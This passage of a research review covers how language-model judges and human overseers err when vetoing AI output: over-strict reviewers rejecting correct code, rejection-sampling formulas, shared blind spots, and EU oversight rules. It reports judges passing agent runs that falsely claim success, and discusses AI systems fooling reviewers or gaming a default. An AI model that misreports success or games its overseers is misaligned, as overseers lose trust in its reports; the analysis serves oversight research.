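| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false rejection rates ranged from about 2% to 59%. The models wrongly rejected 325 modules and missed 59 bugs. But the best reviewers made few errors of either kind, so a model can catch bugs without being too strict.

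Mahmud read the wrong rejections and found three common causes. Models misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements that weren't in the specification, or treated legal constructs from SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog, as errors. A few apparent errors came from the test itself. All 12 models rejected one "correct" module that seems to contradict its own specification. Mahmud removed six other pairs because their "buggy" modules failed only through quirks of the simulation. Those six had accounted for half of the apparent missed bugs.

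Much of the strictness seems to come from the models' threshold for flagging a module. Mahmud also showed the models both modules of a pair at once and asked which one met the specification. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the correct module in both orders in 97% of pairs, but it judged both modules correctly in only 87% when it saw them separately. It flagged both modules in some pairs even though it could tell which one was correct. A reviewer in real use has no correct version to compare with. Some of the weaker models also changed their answer when the two modules swapped places.

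With these reviewers, a minority veto would reject too many correct modules. Rejecting every module that either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged would have caught all the bugs, but it would also have rejected 14.0% of the correct modules, compared with 1.8% for Haiku alone. It may be better to treat the modules that reviewers disagree on as undecided. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of those, which would leave nine for engineers to simulate. Asking the same model again is less useful, because when Mahmud had three models review each module five times, each model gave the same verdict all five times on at least 93% of modules.

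Jin and Chen found the same strictness with ordinary software. They gave five models correct and buggy versions of more than 700 short programs, and tried three prompts. The shortest asked only whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

On the largest of the three sets of programs, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones with the shortest prompt. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs. When the prompt asked for a fix as well, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct programs, nearly nine in ten. The longer prompts mostly made GPT-4o more likely to flag any program, correct or buggy, and did not clearly improve its ability to tell the two apart.

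The models seldom justified these rejections with complaints about style. In 48% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the stated reason was an error in the logic, often without an example to show it, and 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task.

Strict judges also appear outside programming. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded answers to legal questions by comparing them with the official answers. It rejected 15% of the answers people considered correct and accepted only about 3% of those they considered incorrect. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that scores mathematics answers and accepts 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of right ones.

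### Which verdict deserves more trust

A strict reviewer's endorsements can be more reliable than its flags. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 flagged 112 of the 114 buggy modules but also 67 of the 114 correct ones, so 63% of its flags were right. It endorsed the other 47 correct modules and 2 buggy ones, so 96% of its endorsements were right.

The agreeable judges have the opposite problem. When 7.5% of comments are invalid, a judge that catches 25% of invalid comments and passes 96% of valid ones is right in 94% of its endorsements. That is only slightly better than endorsing every comment, which would be right 92.5% of the time. The table compares the two judges at both base rates, assuming their error rates stay the same.

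| Judge | Share of outputs that are bad | Share of flags right | Share of endorsements right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on hardware | 50% | 63% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 on hardware | 7.5% | 12% | 99.7% |
| Agreeable judge | 50% | 86% | 56% |
| Agreeable judge | 7.5% | 34% | 94% |

At the lower base rate, even the agreeable judge's flags are mostly wrong, although it flags fewer than 6% of the comments. Changes in odds give a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the base rate. A flag from GPT-4.1 multiplies the odds that a module is bad by only 1.7, while an endorsement multiplies the odds that it is good by about 24. The 24 is rough because it rests on just two missed bugs. For the agreeable judge, the corresponding figures are about 6 for a flag and 1.3 for an endorsement.

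Each judge's more informative verdict is the one it gives less readily. Someone who acts only on flags would therefore learn more from each of the agreeable judge's flags, but that judge misses most of the bad work. The best reviewers' flags and endorsements are almost equally reliable. On Mahmud's test, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5 was right in 98% of its flags and 97% of its endorsements.

### What may decide the direction

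The choice of model can't fully explain the difference between the two sets of results, because both experiments included GPT-4.1. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, every model, including GPT-4.1, caught at most 53.5% of the invalid comments and passed at least 83.8% of the valid ones. In Mahmud's experiment, GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the bugs but passed only 41% of the correct modules.

The task may explain part of this. Jain and colleagues' models mostly judged criticisms of code. A model that accepts an invalid criticism may be seeing a fault in code that has none, which is the same mistake as rejecting a correct program. Models that too readily judge code to be faulty would therefore look agreeable in the first experiment and strict in the second. This can't fully explain the results, though, because some models also accept wrong answers to mathematics problems.

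The prompts may also have encouraged the kind of error that each study found, but neither study tested this. Jain and colleagues presented the comments as a teaching assistant's work, and the example in their prompt showed a valid comment, although the prompt also warned that some comments might be invalid. Mahmud told the models not to assume that code works just because its syntax is valid.

Models can also err in opposite directions on the same task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), where models judge whether responses respect human rights, Grok, Gemini and the Qatari model Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by at least 14 to one when the prompt included no examples, but only about five to one when it included some.

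Asking for reasons made GPT-4o stricter in Jin and Chen's experiment but GPT-4.1 more lenient in Mahmud's. This is probably because Jin and Chen asked for the verdict before the explanation, while Mahmud tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. With that prompt, GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Most of that change came from a lower threshold for accepting outputs. Gemma 4 31B improved more clearly, with its false rejection rate falling from 38.6% to 15.8% and no increase in missed bugs.

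Mahmud also tested the two parts of the new prompt separately on three models. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, even without the instruction to work step by step. The instruction alone, with the verdict still first, didn't help. When the verdict came first, the reasoning after it sometimes supported the opposite verdict. Gemma 4, for example, labeled a module correct, then worked through its logic and concluded that it was buggy.

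A model's description of how it did the work can also move a judge's threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria and a handful of customer reviews. Each recommendation either met every criterion or broke exactly one, in which case the reviews included one that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its choice, from no account to a long one that claimed to have verified the broken criterion. They also varied whether each review named the restaurant it was about.

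When the reviews didn't name the restaurants, the models caught about 99% of the bad recommendations without any account and 100% with the longest one. But the share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%, and their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones barely changed. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the extra strictness is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

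About 60% of these wrong rejections came with the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Leaving the recommendation undecided would have been reasonable, but the models had to accept or reject it. Naming the restaurants eliminated this objection and made wrong rejections much rarer. Even then, three of the five models rejected more good recommendations as the account grew more detailed. The other two, both versions of Claude Opus, barely changed.

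Judges of AI agents that operate computers can instead be too lenient when the agent gives a confident account. In *OSReward* (2026), such judges wrongly accepted runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected them. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The judges relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to pass failed runs in which the agent claimed success at the end.

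The contrast could be due to how visible the flaw was. In the restaurant experiment, a short written review revealed the problem, while a judge of computer use had to notice from screenshots that the agent hadn't finished. A confident account may therefore make judges more suspicious when the evidence is easy to read and more trusting when it is harder to read. Neither study varied the flaw's visibility, so this is only a plausible explanation.

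### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reviewer that flags almost everything will catch most bad work even if it doesn't understand what is wrong with it. Mahmud therefore examined the explanations for all 1,309 correct flags. Two language models judged whether each explanation named the real defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models labelled false.

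About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. GPT-4.1 gave a false reason for 9 of its 112 correct flags, so only 103 of its 179 flags (58%) pointed to a real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, flagging 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explaining the bug in only 41%.

In one case, the specification required a circuit to change state only on a clock signal, but the module could also reset without waiting for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 flagged the module because they mistook legal syntax for an error, and never mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the syntax was legal but also overlooked the reset, so it passed the module. The first two models got credit for catching the bug and Gemini didn't, although all three had missed it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give because, in its task, a judge can easily flag a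 module for the wrong reason.

Jin and Chen also used GPT-4o to compare the models' reasons for correct rejections with the known bugs. The reasons matched the bug's symptom more than 90% of the time, but its type only 38–75% of the time, depending on the model and the set of programs. Symptoms such as "incorrect output" are easy to get right, and the types can overlap. In one program meant to count the digits in a number, the loop stopped at the wrong value. The model described this as missing logic, while the benchmark classed it as a wrong value. A wrong diagnosis does little harm if the flag only blocks the code, but it may mislead the person who has to repair it.

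If a reviewer also proposes a fix, running the code can test whether the flag was justified. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's fix. If the original passed the tests and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they reversed the rejection. On the largest set of programs, with the longest prompt, this cut GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 89% to 40%, while its false acceptance rate rose from 0% to 0.4%. The method needs good tests, however. Jin and Chen had the benchmark's own tests and new ones from GPT-4o, but a reviewer of new code may have no reliable tests.

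### Models that judge their own work

In a small experiment, Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found that a model was too strict with its own work, though people often worry that it will be too kind. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Gemini and gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer, then each reviewed those answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the counts.

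| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Share of flags right | Share of endorsements right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 69% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 96% | 71% |

The model was a strict judge of its own answers, so its endorsements were more reliable than its flags. The outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, was lenient, so its flags were more reliable than its endorsements. It also seems to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d-prime of about 2.2 compared with 1.5. But Tanveer counted the 16% of its replies that were unreadable as acceptances, which made it look more lenient than it was.

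Other tests, however, have found favouritism. In Mahmud's check of explanations, both main judging models were more lenient towards explanations from their own developer's models, by up to 9 percentage points.

Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce a model's preference for its own output and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

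## What a veto alone can do: rejecting and trying again

An overseer who can't dependably endorse an AI system's work may still be able to veto bad work and ask for another attempt. The system keeps making proposals until the overseer lets one pass, and that one is used. Computer scientists call this rejection sampling. The proposal is used as if the overseer had endorsed it, although the overseer has only failed to find a reason to veto it. How safe this is depends on what share of the proposals that pass are good.

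Write p for the share of proposals that are good, r for the false rejection rate and a for the false acceptance rate. A single try can end in three ways:

- A good proposal passes, with probability p(1 − r).
- A bad proposal passes, with probability (1 − p)a.
- The overseer vetoes the proposal, and the system tries again.

If every try has the same odds, the vetoed ones don't affect the quality of the proposal that finally passes. The share of survivors that are good is then the same as the share of endorsements that are right. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give formulas for this share and for the average number of tries:

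Share of survivors that are good = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

Average number of tries = 1 / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

The table uses an overseer who wrongly vetoes 10% of good proposals and misses 5% of bad ones.

| Share of proposals that are good | Share of survivors that are good | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 82% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 17 |

When only 1% of proposals are good, 17 tries is a misleadingly short wait, because a bad proposal usually gets through before a good one does. An overseer who never passed a bad proposal would need 111 tries on average.

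When a proposal passes this overseer's review, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of (1 − r)/a, which is 18. If 1% of proposals are good and the overseer wants 90% of those that pass to be good, the odds have to rise by a factor of 891. To achieve that while wrongly rejecting 10% of good proposals, the overseer could pass only about one in every 1,000 bad ones.

The formulas assume that p, r and a are the same on every try. These values may change if the system revises its proposal in response to the overseer's objections, or if developers train it on the vetoes.

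### Reviewers who miss the same flaws

Adding reviewers seems likely to catch more bad proposals. Suppose three reviewers have the error rates above and any one of them can veto a proposal, which is the strictest form of the minority veto. If they make mistakes independently, 73% of good proposals and one in 8,000 bad ones will get past all three. Even if only 1% of proposals are good, 98% of those that pass will be good.

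Suppose instead that 4% of bad proposals have a flaw that none of the three reviewers can recognise. Each reviewer alone still misses 5% of bad proposals, so testing them one at a time would not reveal this shared blind spot. The table shows the results when 1% of proposals are good and reviewers wrongly veto good proposals independently of each other.

| Reviewers who must all pass a proposal | Share of survivors that are good | Average number of tries |
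|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 17 |
| Three, with independent misses | 98% | 135 |
| Three, with 4% of bad proposals fooling all of them | 16% | 21 |
| Ten, with 4% of bad proposals fooling all of them | 8% | 23 |

Ten reviewers do worse than three because each extra reviewer vetoes some good proposals and none of them catches the shared 4%.

Language models do miss some of the same errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed how eight model judges rated answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six judges. The judges accepted 51% of wrong answers on average, so only about 15% would have got past that many if the judges' mistakes had been independent.

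Collecting more verdicts therefore didn't help on MATH-500. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by only 3%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right answers by 7%. An organisation would have to measure how often its reviewers miss the same flaws before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

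The reviewer can also share blind spots with the system that makes the proposals. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Reviewing helped most when the reviewer came from a different model family (a group of related models, such as Llama or Qwen) and least when a model reviewed its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

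A reviewer from another model family may still share the blind spots of the model it reviews, though. Iyengar found that a Llama model and a Gemma model, from different developers, tended to fail on the same mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates.

### Can more tries make up for wrong vetoes?

In an online debate about whether people could judge AI-written proposals for AI alignment, one participant argued that accepting bad proposals matters much more than rejecting good ones. They reasoned that an overseer can make up for wrongly vetoing good proposals by using more computation to produce new ones, but can't make up for accepting bad proposals that way.

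This is exactly right if the overseer never passes a bad proposal. Every proposal that passes is then good, even if the overseer also vetoes 90% of the good ones. If 20% of proposals are good, such an overseer would need 50 tries on average to pass one, which may be practical if proposals take little effort to produce and review.

If some bad proposals pass, wrong vetoes slow the process and also lower the quality of the survivors. For the overseer who misses 5% of bad proposals, with 20% of proposals good as before, raising the false rejection rate from 10% to 55% increases the average number of tries from 4.5 to 7.7 and reduces the share of survivors that are good from 82% to 69%. The additional tries don't make up for the wrong vetoes, because each try is another chance for a bad proposal to pass.

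The argument still supports a strict threshold. The reviewer in the earlier threshold example misses 20% of bad proposals and wrongly vetoes 10% of good ones. With a stricter threshold, the same reviewer misses 5% and wrongly vetoes 32%. If 20% of proposals are good, the stricter threshold raises the share of survivors that are good from 53% to 77%, and nearly doubles the average number of tries needed to get a survivor, from 2.9 to 5.7. Extra computation can make up for the wrong vetoes because the stricter threshold removes 75% of the bad proposals that would otherwise pass, but only 24% of the good ones.

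More tries can't help if the reviewer rejects every good answer to a task. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, mention this possibility but say it is unclear whether it arises in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) has evidence that it does. It tests programs that language models write to check whether an AI agent has completed a task. Between 88% and 96% of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every example they were given for their task, good or bad. A false rejection rate of 10% could therefore mean that one good answer in ten is rejected at random, or that on one task in ten every good answer is rejected and any answer that passes is bad.

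Wrong vetoes also matter more when there is no time for another try. Iyengar examined an AI agent's attempts to fix real software problems. With one attempt per problem, the agent fixed 32.5%. When a model judge could reject the attempt, this fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

### Where the proposals come from

The same debate included a more pessimistic argument about p. One participant imagined 2<sup>200</sup> alignment proposals of a given length that would look promising to a human reviewer, of which only 2<sup>100</sup> would work. A system that picked at random from the promising ones would almost never pick one that worked. Another participant guessed that a reviewer who studied each proposal for five years might cut the number of promising ones to 2<sup>150</sup>. Even if every working proposal survived, about a million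 billion failures would remain for each success.

The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that vetoes can't make up for a source that almost never produces good work. An objector pointed out that the same counting argument applies to proposals by people, yet people sometimes produce good ones. People usually try to get the answer right rather than pick at random from everything that sounds convincing, so p is far higher than the count suggests.

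The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an AI system would try to solve the problem or only to satisfy the reviewer, and partly about how hard reviewers are to fool. One participant thought fooling people who had little time would be easier than doing good work, but that this could reverse in a long evaluation with well-informed critics.

### The ceiling on repeated attempts

Stroebl and colleagues studied how imperfect checks limit what repeated attempts can achieve. A system that keeps trying will eventually produce something the reviewer accepts, but more tries can't raise the share of accepted outputs that are good.

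They demonstrated this with two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The overseer's veto was the original set of tests for each task, and the researchers used a much larger set to find out which passing programs were correct. One task asked for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

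Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. Some weaker models could therefore never match the accuracy of a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, however many tries they had.

On the same tasks, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, perhaps because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Both findings can be true, though they seem to conflict, because this one is a share of wrong programs and the other is a share of passing programs. For example, if a weak model is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 78% of its passing programs are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its passing programs are right.

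An overseer who measures the false acceptance rate on one model's work may therefore underestimate it for a stronger model. Iyengar could remove the difference for judges that give scores by setting a separate threshold for each model, but a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to adjust.

### When to stop trying

Repeated attempts can do harm even when they cost nothing. Stroebl and colleagues counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each faulty program that passed as a loss of up to 8. With a loss of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested this way. For some weak models it was zero, because accepting their programs did more harm than good on average.

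The limit is low because tasks differ in difficulty. The system solves most easy tasks within a few tries, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, where good proposals are rare. Suppose easy and hard tasks are equally common, and half of proposals are good on easy tasks but only 1% on hard ones. If the overseer wrongly vetoes 10% of good proposals and misses 5% of bad ones, 86% of the proposals that pass on the first try are good, but only 17% of those that pass on the eleventh try are. If the harm from accepting a bad proposal is four times the benefit from accepting a good one, the overseer should stop after two tries.

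Average success rates also underestimate how many tries are needed. According to Iyengar, a small Llama model gets mathematics problems right 27% of the time on average. In ten tries, it produces at least one right answer on 61% of the problems, not the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that models write longer outputs on problems they seldom solve, so giving up on those problems saves more computation than a count of tries would suggest.

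An overseer can't rely on early results to predict how good the accepted proposals can get. Making a reviewer's threshold stricter means the system tries more often before something passes, and Dorner and colleagues proved that the early gains from doing this generally don't determine the final quality of what passes. Results at lenient thresholds reflect how well the reviewer recognises the worst proposals, while results at the strictest thresholds depend on how well it tells good proposals from bad ones that look excellent. In their experiments with Qwen and Llama models, reviewers that gave the same results after a few tries could differ widely after many.

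When a long piece of work is vetoed step by step, the overseer's small errors can build up into what *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* calls "catastrophic failures". Suppose 80% of proposed steps are good and the overseer has the same error rates as before. About 98.6% of the steps that pass will be good, but only 76% of 20-step plans will have no bad steps. A later veto could still save a flawed plan if the overseer notices the problem and the system can go back and replace the earlier step.

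### Choosing among survivors and setting a goal

Several proposals may survive, and a veto gives the overseer no way to rank them. Collecting more survivors doesn't help if the overseer then picks one at random. In Iyengar's simulations of programming tasks, stopping at the first program to pass was about as successful as using the whole budget, and it used 5–25% less.

A reviewer who can rank proposals may do better than one who can only accept or reject them, but only if the highest-ranked proposals really are better. Iyengar tested ranking by submitting the answer with the highest combined score from a group of model judges and scoring models. On MATH-500, 86–93% of the answers submitted this way were correct, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, however, the highest-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, while accepting or rejecting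 answers with a single judge gave 46–49%.

Vetoes also let the proposer decide what to aim for. A client who rejects only unsafe building designs may end up with a safe building that nobody needs, or one that uses the builder's own overpriced materials. The client can veto those designs too, but only by knowing what the building is for and recognising when a design doesn't serve that purpose. Similarly, an overseer who can recognise only danger can limit what an AI system does but can't direct it towards anything useful.

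### When the overseer rejects everything

The system also needs a default for when every proposal fails, and researchers choose different ones. Iyengar submits no answer and counts the task as a failure. Lu and colleagues allow up to ten attempts and keep the last one if the reviewer rejects them all. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses one procedure in which the system produces a batch of answers and returns any one of them if none passes.

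Returning a rejected answer makes sense in a benchmark where a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, but it defeats the purpose of a veto. If 1% of proposals are good, an overseer with a 10% false rejection rate and a 5% false acceptance rate will reject all ten of a system's tries 55% of the time. If the overseer then uses the last proposal anyway, only 7% of the proposals used will be good, compared with 15% if it uses only those it accepted.

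The default therefore has to be acceptable to the overseer, since it may happen often. Rejecting a change to working software is usually safe because the old version keeps running. But if a doctor rejects every treatment an AI system suggests for a seriously ill patient, the patient goes untreated. Stopping a vehicle may be safe in a car park but dangerous on a motorway. Someone who benefits from the default could also bring it about by submitting only unacceptable proposals until time runs out.

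Even a safe default can be costly if it delays something useful. Let G be the benefit of using a good proposal instead of the default, L the harm of using a bad one instead of the default, and c the cost of another try, including the delay. Another try is worthwhile if

p(1 − r)G > (1 − p)aL + c

With the same overseer and 20% of proposals good, another try is worthwhile if 0.18G > 0.04L + c. If the harm from a bad proposal is four times the benefit from a good one (L = 4G), c must be less than 2% of G. If only 1% of proposals are good, then even when c is zero, another try is worthwhile only if G is at least 5.5 times L.

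The formula measures both G and L against the default, so a dangerous default changes when a veto makes sense. If waiting could kill a patient, a mediocre treatment may be better than none, so the doctor has reason to veto less readily.

### Vetoes that come too late

A veto can't prevent harm that happens before the reviewer objects. If an AI agent acts once a second and a person needs ten minutes to review each action, the agent will have taken 600 more actions by the time the person objects to the first. The person may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't undo the leak of a secret.

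An overseer can avoid this by holding each action until the review is complete. This causes delays, so an organisation might hold only the actions it can't undo and let the others go ahead, with a veto available afterwards. It would then need to know which actions are reversible, and for how long. A commenter on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission website, points out that most current tools can show that someone overrode a system, but far fewer can show that the action was still reversible at that moment.

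Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require some of these powers for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in hiring and law enforcement. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). This wording implies that stopping is not always safe in itself, but Article 14 does not specify what a safe state would be for each kind of system.

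Article 14 requires more than a veto. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, no one may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Member states and the EU can make exceptions to this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule gives less protection if both people make the same mistake, as they might when a suspect closely resembles someone else.

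These requirements do not yet apply in December 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are part of regulated products (Council of the EU, 2026). Most systems already in use by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

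## What an AI system learns from rejections alone

Developers can also use an overseer's vetoes to train the AI system that makes the proposals. They commonly train a language model by having it attempt a problem several times, scoring each attempt, and making the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the overseer can reliably flag bad outputs but not endorse good ones, the model has to learn from rejected outputs, with no trustworthy examples of good ones.

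### Where the probability goes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Training on a rejected output lowers the scores of its tokens, so other tokens have to become more likely.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, work out which alternatives gain when an option is rejected. If the rejected option had probability p, its score falls in proportion to 1 − p. The score of every other option rises in proportion to that option's own probability, so the alternatives the model already favoured gain the most.

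As a simplified example, suppose a model chooses between four complete answers, and a reviewer rejects answer A.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 50% | −0.50 | 32% |
| B | 30% | +0.30 | 43% |
| C | 15% | +0.15 | 19% |
| D | 5% | +0.05 | 6% |

A single rejection has made B the model's most probable answer, which is good if B is right. If D is right, the rejection has barely helped, and the most probable answer is now a different wrong one. Rejecting B next would move much of its probability back to A, which would rise to 46%, while D would still be at 6%. Endorsing D at the start, with the same step size, would have raised it from 5% to 16%, but the model would have had to produce D first, which it does only once in 20 tries on average.

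A bare rejection contains no information about which alternative is right, so the model's existing preferences determine what replaces the rejected answer. Training on rejections alone therefore works well only if those preferences are already good.

Training on rejections penalizes good words too, since most words in a wrong answer are fine, but this does less damage than one might expect. When the model assigns a token a 99% probability, a penalty lowers that token's score by only 0.01 on the table's scale, which helps protect grammar and other basic knowledge. The penalties also stop once the model no longer gives wrong answers to a problem.

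Some training methods treat unflagged outputs as if they had been endorsed. GRPO, a widely used method, adjusts each attempt's score by comparing it with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If a flagged attempt scores −1 and an unflagged one scores 0, a group of four with one flag averages −0.25. The flagged attempt's adjusted score is then −0.75, and the other three each get +0.25. Training therefore reinforces all three, though nobody has endorsed them. Zhu and colleagues turned off the comparison with the average when they trained on rejections alone.

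### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems with known answers. The model attempted each problem eight times, and an automatic check marked the attempts right or wrong. Some versions learned only from the right answers, some only from the wrong ones, and some from both. The researchers then gave each version up to 256 tries at new problems and counted a problem as solved if any try was right. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two tests.

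| Training | MATH, one try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

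On MATH, training on wrong answers alone gave almost the same one-try accuracy as training on both right and wrong answers. It also left the 256-try result unchanged, whereas training on right answers alone lowered it by almost six points. Rewarding right answers concentrates probability on solutions the model has already found, at the expense of others that might work. The 256-try results on AIME 2025 are less informative because the test has only 30 problems, and the original model and the one trained on wrong answers differ by two.

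The 96.9% on MATH was unchanged, so the model could reach right answers to about as many problems as before, but it did so on the first try more often. This would be expected if rejections mostly shift probability towards answers the model could already produce.

A clearer example is a second model, Qwen3-4B, which normally reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this reasoning mode turned off. Training it to avoid its wrong answers raised its one-try accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with the mode on. Training on right answers did not improve it. The model already had the ability, and rejecting its wrong answers was enough to bring it out.

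Training on wrong answers alone stopped helping after hundreds of steps, and performance noticeably declined. Including right answers at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline. The experiment also used an automatic check against known answers, a far more complete source of flags than most overseers have.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and got less encouraging results. Training on wrong answers did preserve exploration: the models' choices stayed more varied, their answers grew longer, and more of their word sequences had not appeared earlier in training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only right or only wrong answers helped, but less than training on both. On a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's examples, training on either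 kind alone harmed performance.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without that preparation, training on wrong answers produced no steady progress and eventually led to garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens and towards irrelevant ones. This kind of training uses only the final verdict, so it penalises even the many sensible steps in a wrong solution. Where there was only one sensible way to continue, penalising it shifted probability to continuations that made no sense.

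Training Qwen3-8B-Base on right answers alone also went wrong, because the model learned to guess answers without working them out. Of the fixed weightings that Tang and colleagues compared on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best gave right answers half the weight of wrong ones. Both papers support giving rejections more weight than endorsements, but neither supports dropping endorsements. All the models in both papers are Qwen models or derived from one, so other models may respond differently.

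### Human rejections without approved examples

People's approvals can be poor training examples. To teach a model to avoid harmful responses, developers often show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They then train the model to imitate the preferred response, even if it was only the less harmful of the two.

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use human rejections and discard the approvals. They first examined the approved responses in existing datasets. In one dataset, HH, GPT-4 preferred the approved response to the rejected one in only 34% of pairs, though some of the rest may have been ties. An automatic classifier classified 34% of the approved responses as toxic. Another detector, which mainly recognises explicit abuse, flagged 4%, so the measured rate depends heavily on how toxicity is defined.

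Duan and colleagues argue that people identify bad responses more readily than good ones. Their figures for two other datasets allow a rough test of this claim. The table's last two columns are calculated from the first three and treat each preference as a verdict on whether the response was safe.

| Dataset | Only the approved response safe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Approved responses that were safe | Rejected responses that were unsafe |
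|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 37% | 16% | 47% | 53% | 84% |
| Llama 2 safety data | 18% | 47% | 35% | 65% | 53% |

Rejections are more reliable than approvals in PKU-SafeRLHF but less reliable in the Llama 2 data. The base rate of unsafe responses explains the difference: it was about 66% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 44% in the Llama 2 data. Approved examples can be noisy, but these figures don't show that people are better at recognising bad responses than good ones.

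Duan and colleagues also found that rejections weren't enough by themselves. Their starting model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, scored 1.36 on a measure of harmfulness where lower is better. Training it only to make the rejected responses less likely reduced the score to 1.21, and GPT-4 preferred the new responses to the original model's in only 20% of comparisons.

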